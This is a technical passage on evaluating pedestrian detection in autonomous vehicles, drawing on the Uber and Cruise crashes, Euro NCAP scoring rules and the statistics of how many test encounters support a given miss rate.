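The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held off braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because it was concerned about false alarms, and it relied on the operator to step in. After the pause, the system was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Instead, it sounded an alert and began planning a gradual slowdown, and the car hit her at 63 km/h. If the system had called for hard braking as soon as it recognised the emergency, the impact speed would have been roughly 50 km/h, allowing for the usual half-second delay. On the American injury curve,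 that lowers the risk of serious injury from about 80% to 56%.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, yet the software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing there.

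Uber's software could have predicted the Tempe pedestrian's crossing under any label if it had kept her earlier positions and extended her motion. The crash therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one often drawn from it, that a vehicle must classify people correctly. Uber later changed the software so that a new label no longer erased an object's history, added crossing between junctions as a possible goal for pedestrians, and removed the one-second pause. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software classified her as a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h.

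A perception test that checked only whether the software detected something at her position would have scored this encounter as a success. The test also has to record whether the software tracked her continuously and where it predicted she would go.

### San Francisco, 2023

A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how general obstacle detection works and what its limits are. A woman was crossing a street against the signal when oncoming traffic stopped her halfway. A human-driven Nissan hit her at 35 km/h and threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise commissioned a review of the collision from Exponent, an engineering consultancy, and published a partly redacted version (Cruise, 2024).

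The robotaxi correctly tracked the woman as a pedestrian for 35 seconds, until the Nissan hit her. Within the next second, its classification and tracking of her became intermittent. It braked and steered 0.25 seconds before it hit her because it had detected occupied space ahead. That was too late to help much, and the impact speed was 30 km/h.

Exponent calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact with the pedestrian. She landed in the lane at that moment, so the software would have had no time to process the event. According to the review, the robotaxi might not have avoided her even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her.

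In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, builds a single timeline from the published material and gives more weight to the earlier signs. Nearly two seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the paths the robotaxi predicted for them were already consistent with a collision, but its software did not consider that the two might collide. Koopman compares what followed to forgetting a pedestrian who has just been hit a few feet away.

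The distances support Koopman's view. When the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi was travelling at 28 km/h, more than 20 metres from where it later struck her. By the braking figures above, it needed about 8 metres to stop. Exponent is right that many human drivers would not have reacted in time, and it may have had reasons that the redactions hide. But a vehicle that slows whenever someone is hit in the next lane would have had room to stop.

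After the impact, the robotaxi stopped with the woman underneath it. About a twentieth of a second later, it moved off again to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres, at up to 12 km/h. According to Cruise's published review, the software's classification of her played no part in this movement. After a collision, the software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a vulnerable road user, so even an unlabelled object received the most cautious treatment.

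The software got the woman's position wrong because the vehicle's own body hid most of her from the lidars, leaving only her raised leg in view. It therefore classified the collision as a side impact instead of a frontal one, and its response to a side impact was to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. A map error contributed. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but the map showed that lane's edge in the wrong place. One camera recorded the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

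Treating unidentified objects with caution therefore helps little if the software loses track of them. In both collisions, the software had detected the woman seconds earlier and then discarded or lost the information about her. Tests that use only standing and walking people would not expose this failure. Developers also need test cases in which a person falls, lies on the road or drops below the sensors' view, and the correct response is for the vehicle to stay where it is until someone has checked.

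Neither system drives on public roads any more. Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer, in 2020. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023 so that they would stay stationary after similar collisions, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. The faults were specific to the two designs, so they don't show how often today's vehicles lose track of people.

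### Driving models without an object list

Both investigations relied on a record of the objects the software had detected, how it had labelled them and where it had predicted they would go. Some newer systems, called end-to-end, have no such record. They use a single network to turn sensor data into a driving path. Tesla, which began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin in June 2025, uses such a network with cameras and no lidar. In January 2026 Nvidia released Alpamayo 1, an open research model that turns camera video into a driving path and a written explanation.

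Waymo wrote in December 2025 that it trains its driving model end to end but still has it list objects and road features, which the company uses for checking. Testers can calculate recall from this list. However, a good score is weaker evidence than before, because the network may list a wheelchair user but not use that detection when it chooses a path. Alpamayo's explanations have the same weakness, since a sentence that mentions a pedestrian doesn't prove that the pedestrian affected the path.

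Without any list of objects, recall and miss rate can't be calculated. This is a practical problem for a safety case because UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products, requires at least the rates of missed and ghost objects as evidence that perception works acceptably, according to Hoss and colleagues, who reviewed a draft of the standard. They also cite NHTSA's testing framework, which favours testing perception's output because it shows at what range the vehicle detects an obstacle and whether it gets the class, position and size right. A driving path doesn't show any of these directly.

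Testers still need to test the sensors themselves, whatever software processes the data, because no network can respond to a signal the sensors didn't capture. They can measure how many lidar points land on a child at 50 metres, or how much a dark coat stands out from the road in a camera image.

The rest must become tests of the vehicle's response, using the same slices. Testers can run the same scene twice, once with an adult in it and once without, and compare the vehicle's paths. If the vehicle should give way but its path hardly changes, the encounter counts as a failure. They can also replace the adult with a child, a wheelchair user or someone in a reflective jacket and record how much later the vehicle begins to slow.

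Response tests have fewer encounters to use than recall tests. A recording of a busy street might contain 100 pedestrians who all count towards recall, but perhaps only five come close enough that the vehicle needs to change its path. For the other 95, keeping the same path is correct whether or not the network detected them. Developers can stage more close encounters on a track or simulate them. They can't rely on recordings alone, because once the vehicle brakes, the recording no longer matches what its sensors would pick up.

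A car that slows near a pedestrian may not be reacting to her. In Tempe, Uber's car slowed from 72 to about 70 km/h before its software recognised the emergency, but according to the NTSB, it was slowing for a planned right turn at the next junction. A tester who looked only at speed might have thought it was reacting to the woman, though a second run without her would have shown the same slowdown.

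## How the choice of people and scoring rules changes a test result

Testers usually report a fraction, whether they score a list of detected objects or the path a vehicle takes. A miss rate is the number of people they count as missed divided by the number they count as present. Testers determine much of both numbers before they run the software, when they choose the recordings and write the scoring rules. Two careful teams can therefore report very different miss rates for the same software.

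### The mix of people in a test set

Testers can include people in the proportions a vehicle would meet on the road, or they can deliberately collect the cases they consider most dangerous. The overall miss rate depends on that choice:

overall miss rate = sum over all groups of (share of the test set × miss rate of the group).

The figures below are invented. The software is the same in both columns, and only the mix of people differs.

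| Group | Miss rate | Street mix | Balanced mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| People walking by day | 1% | 89.5% | one third |
| People walking at night | 5% | 10% | one third |
| Wheelchair users | 20% | 0.5% | one third |
| **Overall miss rate** | | **1.5%** | **8.7%** |

The street mix estimates how often a vehicle would miss someone in ordinary service. The balanced mix overstates that rate, but it is much better at exposing a problem in a small group. If a software update raised the miss rate for wheelchair users from 20% to 40%, the overall miss rate would rise from 1.5% to 1.6% with the street mix and from 8.7% to 15.3% with the balanced mix.

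A developer can collect a balanced test set, score each group separately and weight the results by how common each group is on the road. The weighting works only if the developer knows the real proportions, and the available sources disagree. Petersson and colleagues compared three collections of crashes in which a human-driven car hit a pedestrian walking straight across its path.

| Source | Crashes in daylight | Crashes at a designated crossing |
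|---|---|---|
| German injury crashes | 72% | 23% |
| Swedish insurance claims | 48% | 61% |
| Swedish fatal crashes | 43% | 55% |

The type of crossing is unknown in 15% of the German crashes, which is too few to explain the difference. These proportions can noticeably change a test result. The eight detection programs that Li and colleagues tested missed 21.7% of adults by day and 41.9% at night. Weighting these rates by the share of German crashes that happened in daylight gives an overall miss rate of 27%, compared with 33% using the daylight share of Swedish fatal crashes.

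Weighting can change the share of each crash type within a single database. In the unweighted German data, pedestrians crossing straight ahead of the car account for 69% of pedestrian crashes and reversing cars for 7%. When the data are weighted to match all police-reported crashes, the shares are 52% and 17%.

Crashes also differ from ordinary traffic in speed. At the two Scandinavian junctions where Petersson and colleagues measured traffic, cars averaged 24 and 16 km/h two seconds before the crossing, well below the 37 to 44 km/h in the reconstructed German crashes. The comparison is rough because the places differ, but it suggests that a test set of ordinary traffic would be mostly slow encounters that leave plenty of time to react.

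A large dataset can have the same weakness. Hsu (2025), in *Verification of Vulnerable Road User Pre-Crash Scenarios in Vision-Based Safety Applications*, audited a dataset used to train pedestrian emergency braking in driver-assistance cars. Hsu listed what the system must detect and the situations that come before a crash, then used open-source tracking software to sort the pedestrians in the dataset by their paths. The dataset had many pedestrians but no snow, fog, smoke or dust. People on the pavement were better represented than people crossing or directly ahead, and very few were close in front of the car, where the danger is greatest.

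The same audit would work on a test set. If most of the people in the set are on the pavement, recall on that set mainly measures how well the software detects people who are in no immediate danger. An audit based on tracking software can count only the people that software detects, so someone should also check a sample of the images by eye.

### Dummies, simulation and training data

Testers can stage the cases that recordings lack. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), which covers driver assistance, uses an adult and a child pedestrian dummy built to an international standard, so laboratories in different countries can test cars against the same body shapes. But because the adult dummy's body and clothes stay the same, even a hundred runs against it show only how reliably the car responds to that dummy and very little about how it responds to people who look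 different.

Simulation has a similar problem. The 4,928 simulated scenes that Gu and colleagues started from use a short list of characters, so they contain far fewer different people than scenes. Developers can easily add new coats and bodies, but a simulated reflective strip is useful only if it affects the simulated camera as a real strip affects a real one. They can check this by staging some of the simulated cases on a track and comparing the results.

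Developers also have to decide how to separate test data from training data. An encounter filmed at ten frames a second can produce 36 nearly identical images. If a developer randomly assigns four in five frames to training and the rest to testing, almost everyone in the test set will also appear in the training data, wearing the same clothes in the same place. The software may then score well because it has trained on nearly the same images. Assigning each recording entirely to training or testing prevents most of this overlap. Holding back an entire city or season is stricter, and it shows how well the software detects people on unfamiliar streets or in unfamiliar clothes.

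A test set also becomes less useful the more developers use it. Each time they change the software because it missed someone in the test set, they fit it a little more closely to those people. After enough rounds, the miss rate falls faster on the test set than on the road. Developers can detect the difference with a second test set that they rarely use.

### Scooter riders and other borderline cases

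Testers have to decide who counts as a pedestrian before they can calculate a pedestrian miss rate, and electric scooter riders are classified differently across datasets and test programs. Waymo's public dataset labels them as pedestrians. nuScenes gives them a separate label, which its detection benchmark excludes. Euro NCAP treats them as a type of cyclist.

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 people on foot and 50 scooter riders, and the software misses 10 from each group. The pedestrian miss rate is 1.9% if scooter riders count as pedestrians. If the benchmark ignores them, the rate is 1%, and missing one rider in five has no effect on the score.

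The label also affects the score when the software draws a box in the right place but assigns the wrong class. If it labels a scooter rider a pedestrian and the answer key has "cyclist", a strict rule counts one missed cyclist and one false pedestrian, even though the software located the rider correctly. A rule that ignores class counts a success, even though the vehicle's prediction software may then assume the rider will move at walking speed. Recording detection errors and labeling errors separately avoids this problem.

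### Which misses count

Even after the people in a test have been chosen and labeled, the scoring rules can exclude many of them. The Caltech pedestrian benchmark, published in 2009, made one such rule standard by defining a "reasonable" subset of people who were at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. A detection counted if the software's box overlapped the correct one by at least half. Missing or detecting anyone outside the subset did not affect the score. For years, researchers used the miss rate on this subset as their main result.

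The rule suited its purpose of comparing research programs. Detectors of the time missed nearly everyone who was very small in the image, so including those people would have made good and bad programs score about the same. But a pixel limit excludes children at shorter distances than adults, as it did in Li and colleagues' tests. With the Caltech camera, the cut-off is about 36 metres for an adult and 22 metres for a small child. By the braking figures used earlier, a car at 60 km/h needs 28 metres to stop, so the rule excludes a small child at the distance where the car must start to respond.

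The "reasonable" rule excludes another group in danger, people who are less than 65% visible. A child coming out from between two vans is mostly hidden when detecting her would help most.

Many datasets also have ignored regions. Where people stand too close together for labellers to tell them apart, the labellers may draw one box around the whole group and exclude it from scoring. This avoids penalising the software when the labels are unclear, but a single box can leave eight people waiting at a crossing out of the test result.

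The overlap threshold has the opposite effect and can turn detections into misses, as with pedestrians on KITTI. Seen from the side, a cyclist and bicycle might fill a box 1.8 metres long and 1.7 metres high. If the software draws a box around only the rider, 0.8 by 1.5 metres, the overlap is 1.2 ÷ 3.06, or 39%. Under a 50% rule the cyclist counts as missed, although the vehicle would probably brake.

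### One set of detections under three rules

The table below describes an invented street scene with ten people. Overlap is measured between the correct box and the best box the software drew.

| Person | Height in pixels | Visible | Overlap | In or beside the vehicle's path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult on the crossing | 120 | 100% | 80% | yes |
| Adult on the pavement | 95 | 100% | 75% | no |
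| Adult with a pushchair on the pavement | 80 | 90% | 70% | no |
| Adult at a bus stop | 60 | 100% | 60% | no |
| Cyclist crossing ahead | 75 | 100% | 40% | yes |
| Child between parked vans | 55 | 30% | no box | yes |
| Wheelchair user at the kerb | 45 | 100% | no box | yes |
| Adult behind a fence | 70 | 50% | 40% | no |
| Distant adult on the left pavement | 35 | 100% | no box | no |
| Distant adult on the right pavement | 30 | 100% | no box | no |

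Three plausible rules give three miss rates:

| Rule | People counted | People missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with at least 50% overlap | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Only people at least 50 pixels tall and 65% visible, with at least 50% overlap | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Only people in or beside the path, with at least 25% overlap | 4 | 2 | 50% |

The 20% and 50% figures count entirely different people as missed. The size and visibility rule counts only the cyclist as missed, because the software's box was too small. The path rule accepts that box but counts the child and the wheelchair user as missed, both of whom the size and visibility rule excluded.

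The choice of rule can also change which of two software versions scores better. Suppose an update draws good boxes around the child and the wheelchair user but no longer detects the adult at the bus stop. The miss rate rises from 20% to 40% under the size and visibility rule but falls from 50% to zero under the path rule.

The path rule is the most useful of the three for safety, but testers must judge who might enter the vehicle's path. A child on the pavement five metres away could be in front of the vehicle two seconds later. If testers draw the zone around the path too narrowly, they exclude her for the same reason that poor prediction software would ignore her. They should therefore set the zone in advance, based on how fast people can move and the vehicle's stopping distance, and publish the result for everyone alongside the result for people in the zone.

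### Frames and encounters

All three rules score one image at a time. Over a whole drive, counting every frame gives the most weight to the people who stay in view longest, and they are often the easiest to detect.

Suppose a vehicle waits at a red light for 30 seconds while five people stand at the kerb. At ten frames a second, software that detects all five in every frame makes 1,500 correct detections. After the light turns green, a child runs out further along the street and is in view for one second, and the software misses her in all ten frames. Its miss rate is 0.7% if each person is counted once per frame (10 of 1,510), but 17% if each person is counted once per encounter (one of six).

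Frame counts are useful for finding faults because they show at what distance and in what light detections drop out. For judging safety, each person should count once, but testers then need to define a missed encounter. A sensible definition is one in which the software had no stable detection by the last moment when braking could have prevented a collision. That moment depends on speed, so the same detections can pass at 30 km/h and fail at 50 km/h.

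### An audit of 200 risky frames

*Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) shows how much a result can depend on the choice of fraction. Hüger, who works at Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, proposes a way to spend a limited testing budget on the most dangerous conditions. RISC stands for risk-informed slice coverage.

Hüger first asked a language model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, to suggest conditions in which a camera might miss pedestrians. He then reduced the list by hand to six slices and gave each a weight:

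| Slice | Weight | Share of the 1,000 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian close to or overlapping a vehicle | 0.23 | 12.2% |
| Night or low light | 0.19 | 0.2% |
| Small or distant pedestrian | 0.15 | 24.9% |
| Glare | 0.11 | 0.3% |
| Dense crowd | 0.08 | 2.6% |
| Motion blur | 0.05 | 10.0% |

The 1,000 frames came from the Zenseact Open Dataset, a public collection of road recordings. Each frame's risk score is the sum of the weights of its slices, so a frame with small pedestrians, a crowd and a nearby vehicle scores 0.46. Hüger selected 200 frames in three ways: at random, by rules of thumb, and by highest risk score. He ran the smallest version of the YOLOv8 detector on all three sets.

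| How Hüger chose the 200 frames | Frames that count as a discovered failure | People missed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 34.0% | 95.5% |
| By rules of thumb | 35.0% | 94.7% |
| By risk score | 98.5% | 87.3% |

Most of the headline rise in discovered failures, from 34.0% to 98.5%, follows from the definition of a discovered failure, so it doesn't show that the risk score found nearly three times as many dangerous misses. A frame counts as a discovered failure only if the software missed someone in it and the frame belongs to at least one of the six slices. Of the 1,000 frames, 634 belong to none, so a miss in any of those is not counted.

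A random selection of 200 frames would be expected to contain about 73 that belong to a slice, so it could score only about 37% even if the software missed someone in every one of them. It scored 34.0%, or 68 frames. Selection by risk score took all 200 frames from the slices, so it could reach 100%, and it reached 98.5%. Counting only frames in the slices, random selection scored about 93% (68 of roughly 73), compared with 98.5% for the risk score.

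Counting frames leaves little room for a larger difference, because a frame is counted if the software misses even one person in it. In the risk-based set, the 166 frames with small pedestrians contained 2,210 people, about 13 per frame, and the software found only 298. When software misses most people in crowded frames, almost every frame contains a miss. Counting frames would distinguish risky frames from ordinary ones more clearly if the software missed fewer people.

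However, the software missed a smaller share of the people in the frames with the highest risk scores than in random frames. Hüger attributes this to the larger number of people in those frames and to more frames with at least one detected pedestrian, and warns against reading it as better performance.

Hüger's tagging method probably explains part of the effect. The tags for small pedestrians, crowds and nearby vehicles came from a detector's boxes, not from human labels. If the detector found nobody in a frame, the frame could not receive any of those three tags, even if people were there. Some of the worst failures may therefore be among the 634 frames with a score of zero. Hüger acknowledges that the tagging and the evaluation are partly coupled. Human labels, or at least a much stronger detector, would reduce the problem.

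Neither set of miss rates describes how a self-driving vehicle performs. The detection program Hüger tested is small, and he shrank the images to its input size of 640 pixels. With the camera used in the earlier examples, an adult 50 metres away would be about 19 pixels tall in an image 640 pixels wide. He excluded people marked as unclear but set no minimum height, so his count probably includes many people whom the Caltech rule would ignore. The 95% miss rate in his test differs from the 24% that Li and colleagues found for adults partly because the two studies counted different people.

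The study also shows that selecting frames can't make up for missing recordings. The risk score picked both of the night frames in the pool, but two images are too few to support any claim about pedestrian detection at night. It picked none of the three glare frames. Hüger recommends reporting such gaps alongside the results, which affects how any safety claim is worded.

The weights could make these gaps worse. Hüger gave glare and blur low weights because they were uncommon in the 1,000 frames. But blur was defined as the least sharp 10% of frames, and night was far rarer yet received almost four times blur's weight. More importantly, a condition may be rare in a dataset only because the cars seldom recorded in it. If testers then give it a low weight, they carry the gap in the recordings into the test.

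None of the six slices concerns clothing, age or mobility aids. Hüger had asked for conditions that software could identify from simple signals such as brightness or box size, and he dropped a slice for people at crossings because his signals couldn't identify them reliably. Relying on such signals will therefore concentrate testing on darkness, distance and obstruction. These conditions matter most on average, but testing them reveals little about whether variety in appearance causes missed detections. Testing for that requires someone to find and label people such as wheelchair users.

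### How Euro NCAP scores clothing

The largest public attempt to include variety in scored tests is Euro NCAP's, which covers driver assistance. Since January 2026, Euro NCAP has rated how well emergency braking works when its standard tests are changed, because its research had found that cars could do well under ideal conditions and much worse after small changes. According to Palao and colleagues, about 80% of the score for frontal collisions is for a standard range of speeds and impact points, 10% is for an extended range with harder combinations, and 10% is for "robustness layers". A robustness layer is a single change to a standard test, such as a faster pedestrian, low sun or different clothes.

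Their working draft included appearance in every frontal scenario. Its examples were reflective and dark clothing for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, but only a dark colour for cars. This difference fits the premise that people vary more in appearance than vehicles do.

Clothing does earn points under the current rules. Euro NCAP has an "appearance" layer for road users of the same type who differ in colour, accessories or shape. But it is worth very little. A car can earn 5.0 points for pedestrians who cross its path, of which 4.0 are for the standard range, 0.5 for the extended range and 0.5 for robustness. Ten layers apply to each of these scenarios and share the robustness points equally, so

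points for appearance = 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.05, or 1% of the total.

To earn any robustness points in a scenario, the car must also score at least half of the standard points. The formula gives no extra weight to people's greater variety. Only six to nine layers apply in tests with another car, so appearance makes up a larger share of the robustness score there than in tests with crossing pedestrians.

The carmaker supplies the evidence for the appearance layer, following Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026), and no laboratory checks it by dressing the dummy differently. For each type of road user, the carmaker provides at least three video clips of three to five seconds that show the system classifying someone with a different appearance. It also declares that the car's strategy for avoiding a collision stays the same under these conditions.

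Three clips show that a system can detect pedestrians wearing reflective strips, but not how often it does. If it detected only half of them, its maker would need to film about six to obtain three successes. Euro NCAP sets no minimum detection rate. It uses the evidence to judge whether the maker has made reasonable efforts to validate the system, not to compare manufacturers. It accepts some loss of performance if the function remains available and the maker can explain the loss.

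The template includes a detection rate, but makers may leave out figures they consider commercially sensitive. The rate covers only "relevant" objects, meaning those that might trigger emergency braking because of their range, sideways distance and movement. This definition resembles the path rule in the street example and has the same weakness. If a maker takes range to mean the distance at which its own system works, people the system detects too late are not counted.

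One column of the template is for results from the "perception training dataset", which Euro NCAP describes as targeted driving among varied road users and conditions. A detection rate from that column is weak evidence unless the maker kept the scored recordings out of training, and the template has no field for stating whether it did. The template has fields for the shares of urban driving, night driving and wet roads, but not for the shares of children, wheelchair users or people in reflective clothing.

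Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) specifies 26 track-test setups for frontal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, none of which changes anyone's clothes. One makes the pedestrian walk faster, and two start the pedestrian closer to the car's path. Eighteen add clutter such as parked bicycles, bollards, a bin, a second pedestrian or poles of stated thickness. Three change what hides the pedestrian or cyclist, and two add glare from another car's headlamps. Euro NCAP reserves the right to order track checks for darkness, headlamp glare, clutter and obstruction, but not for appearance.

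Palao and colleagues tested four cars and found that changes to the target's speed, direction or starting position generally worsened performance more than changes that affected perception. But some cars did much worse when a parked vehicle, traffic cones or a partly hidden pedestrian was added to a simple test. The researchers also varied clothing, using a dark dress and a high-visibility jacket. They say the variations in the final rules were chosen for their feasibility, repeatability and relevance.

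Even where a laboratory does test the car, the scoring rules affect the result. The maker predicts how the car will perform in each combination of speed and impact point, and the laboratory checks three randomly chosen combinations from the standard range of each pedestrian scenario. Combinations for which the maker predicts failure are excluded from the draw, though they also earn no points. If the car falls short in a check without a robustness layer, the maker can pay for two more runs, and the car passes if it succeeds in both. Suppose the maker predicts full avoidance, but the car avoids the dummy only 80% of the time. Its chance of passing is

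0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.928, or about 93%.

The rule protects a good car from a single unlucky run, but it also makes a car that fails one run in five look more reliable than it is.

These limits are tolerable in a consumer rating, which has to cover more than a hundred models a year with tests that every laboratory can repeat, but they would leave a serious gap in the evidence for a self-driving vehicle. In the IIHS tests, a Honda and a Mazda with driver assistance failed to slow for a dummy in reflective strips, and a maker could earn the appearance points without repeating that test. IIHS and AAA have shown that laboratories can run track tests with different outfits, so a robotaxi developer that borrows Euro NCAP's track setups should add such tests at night, under several levels of street lighting, and count every run in the result.

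## How many cases are needed for each group of people

Even with a sensible scoring rule, testers learn little about a group with few people in the test set. If the software detects 99.5% of 100,000 pedestrians, the 500 it misses could include all 100 wheelchair users in the set.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, found a similar problem with weather and light. They ran YOLOv12 on BDD100K, a public collection of driving images, and counted the people it detected in each set of conditions.

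| Conditions | People present | People detected | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 23% |

This is a research detector, so its low recall doesn't show how well a robotaxi detects people. But its overall recall would still round to 65% if it had missed all 22 people in the fog, and 22 people are too few to measure recall in fog. Even if each was an independent case, the true recall in fog could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 45%.

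### What a clean result proves

Suppose the software misses a fraction p of wheelchair users, and a test contains n independent encounters with them. The chance of a clean result, with no misses at all, is (1 − p)^n. Testers look for the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the software detects every wheelchair user in n test encounters, testers can be 95% confident that its miss rate is no higher than about 3/n. With a higher miss rate, the software would get through all n encounters without a miss less than 5% of the time. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 100 encounters without a miss, the software could still miss about 3% of wheelchair users. To support a miss rate below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 encounters without a miss.

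If one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, test vehicles would have to pass 30 million pedestrians to encounter 30,000 wheelchair users. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% is a more realistic goal, because it takes 299 encounters without a miss, which means passing about 300,000 pedestrians.

Raising the confidence level takes much less extra evidence than showing a lower miss rate. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) applies the same bound to fatal accidents per kilometre. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.99% roughly triples the evidence required, while cutting the tolerated rate to a tenth multiplies it by ten.

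Once the software misses someone, testers look for the miss rate at which the chance of seeing that many misses or fewer is 5%.

| Misses in the test | Upper bound from 100 encounters | Encounters needed to support 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7% | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.2% | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.2% | 105,000 |

Good software can fail such a test by bad luck, so *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) also calculates the chance that a system with a given true failure rate will pass. Software that misses one person in 100,000 is ten times better than the claim requires, but it still has a 26% chance of missing at least one person in 30,000 encounters.

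After a single miss, developers may extend the test to 47,000 encounters and apply the second row of the table, which gives the software another chance to pass. If its true miss rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of passing at one stage or the other is about 7.6%, not 5%. Testers should therefore fix the number of encounters and the permitted number of misses in advance.

Safety tests should also report false detections, because developers can reduce either false or missed detections by allowing more of the other. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, limited false detections of cars by discarding uncertain lidar detections. When they applied their thresholds to new conditions, the thresholds that still met a 1% limit on false detections kept at most 29% of the correct ones.

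### Why 30,000 frames are not 30,000 cases

A developer can collect 30,000 frames of pedestrians in an afternoon, but the formula requires independent cases, and these frames aren't independent. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) explains that whether software detects an object depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. If a dark coat against a dark hedge causes a miss in one frame, it will probably cause another a tenth of a second later.

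Survey statisticians correct for this kind of repetition with the design effect:

equivalent number of independent frames = total frames ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here m is the number of frames per person, and ρ is the correlation between results for the same person. If ρ is 0, the results from a person's frames are uncorrelated, and if it is 1, every frame of a person gives the same result.

With 1,000 people, 30 frames each and a ρ of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.8 = 24.2. The 30,000 frames are equivalent to only about 1,240 independent ones, so a test with no misses supports a miss rate below 0.24%, not 0.01%. Filming the same people for longer hardly helps, because at this correlation 1,000 people can never provide the equivalent of more than 1,250 independent frames.

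The design effect describes the precision of an average, so using it in the zero-miss bound is an approximation. A test with no misses also gives no estimate of ρ, because there are none to compare. Counting each person once is safer and gives a bound of 0.3%.

Cases involving different people can also be dependent if the people appear in the same fog or on the same badly lit street. Patel and Jung tested whether limits on false car detections still held after a change of distance, weather or dataset. Of their 240 comparisons, 168 were conclusive when they treated frames as independent, but only five were when they treated whole recordings as the independent cases. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings of about 20 seconds each, about half of the 299 needed just to choose a threshold for a 1% limit.

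These results concern ghosts, which are detections of objects that aren't there, but misses in one recording also share the same weather and street. If a test vehicle passes the same wheelchair user every morning for a year, the developer has hundreds of encounters but evidence about only one person.

If test results may not be independent, a very long record without failures can be less convincing than a shorter one. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied this for a safety monitor, which checks a vehicle's planned movements and intervenes if they look dangerous. Under their most cautious assumptions, confidence rises at first as results without failures accumulate but eventually falls, because persistently easy conditions could also produce such a record.

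### When the street differs from the test set

The mix of people changes the overall miss rate on the street just as it does in a test set. Suppose the software detects 90% of wheelchair users and 99.8% of other pedestrians. Weighting each group's miss rate by its share gives these results:

| Share of wheelchair users | Overall miss rate | Wheelchair users' share of all misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.21% | 5% |
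| 3% | 0.49% | 61% |

The overall miss rate more than doubles even though the software is the same. A developer might see this after extending a robotaxi service to the streets around a hospital.

The developer can repeat the calculation for any neighbourhood, but the result depends on how well the test measured each group's miss rate. If the 90% detection rate for wheelchair users comes from ten misses in 100 encounters, their true miss rate could be as high as 16%. At that rate and a 3% share, the overall miss rate would be 0.69%.

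Herd and colleagues include this uncertainty in their overall estimate, along with uncertainty about how often each set of conditions occurs. Their estimate of recall for people is still 65%, because they weight each set of conditions by how often it occurs in the same dataset. But the estimate is about as uncertain as one based on 1,150 people, not 24,650.

A developer who doesn't know what mix of groups the vehicle will encounter can require every group to meet the same limit. Patel and Jung point out that any mix of those groups will then meet the limit too, provided that the cases tested within each group resemble those in operation. Testing only manual wheelchairs would not satisfy that condition for streets where many people use powered ones.

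### Many slices and repeated tests

Testing every group separately gives more chances for a misleading pass. If the software is just over the limit in 20 independent groups, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) that at least one passes at 95% confidence.

Patel and Jung recommend dividing the permitted error probability by the number of results used in a safety argument. With 20 slices, 5% becomes 0.25% for each slice, and the upper bound on the miss rate after n encounters without a miss becomes about 6/n. Each slice then needs about 60,000 encounters without a miss to support a miss rate below 1 in 10,000, or 1.2 million for all 20.

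A developer needs this correction if it plans to launch in whichever conditions pass. If it instead commits in advance to launching only when all 20 slices pass, then even without the correction, the chance of launching when one slice is bad is at most 5%.

Small slices can also produce false alarms. Suppose the software misses 1% of people in every slice, and each of the 20 slices has 100 encounters. There is an 81% chance that at least one slice will have three or more misses, making its miss rate look at least three times as high as it really is. Testers should check such a slice with new people before developers spend months trying to fix the software.

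Testing finer slices quickly becomes impractical. Supporting a 1% miss rate for each of the 2,880 combinations in the illustrative pedestrian list would take about 860,000 encounters without a miss, even before correcting for multiple slices.

Reusing a test set creates a similar problem. Suppose the software misses 1% of people, and it misses three in a test of 300 encounters. Developers add similar scenes to the training data, and the next version detects all three people. The test now shows no misses, which appears to support a miss rate of about 1% or less, even if the software has improved only in those three situations.

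A version can pass by luck even without such targeted fixes. If ten versions each miss 1% of people and their results are unrelated, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will get a clean result. The actual chance is usually lower because successive versions tend to miss the same people. However, targeted fixes can make a misleading pass much more likely.

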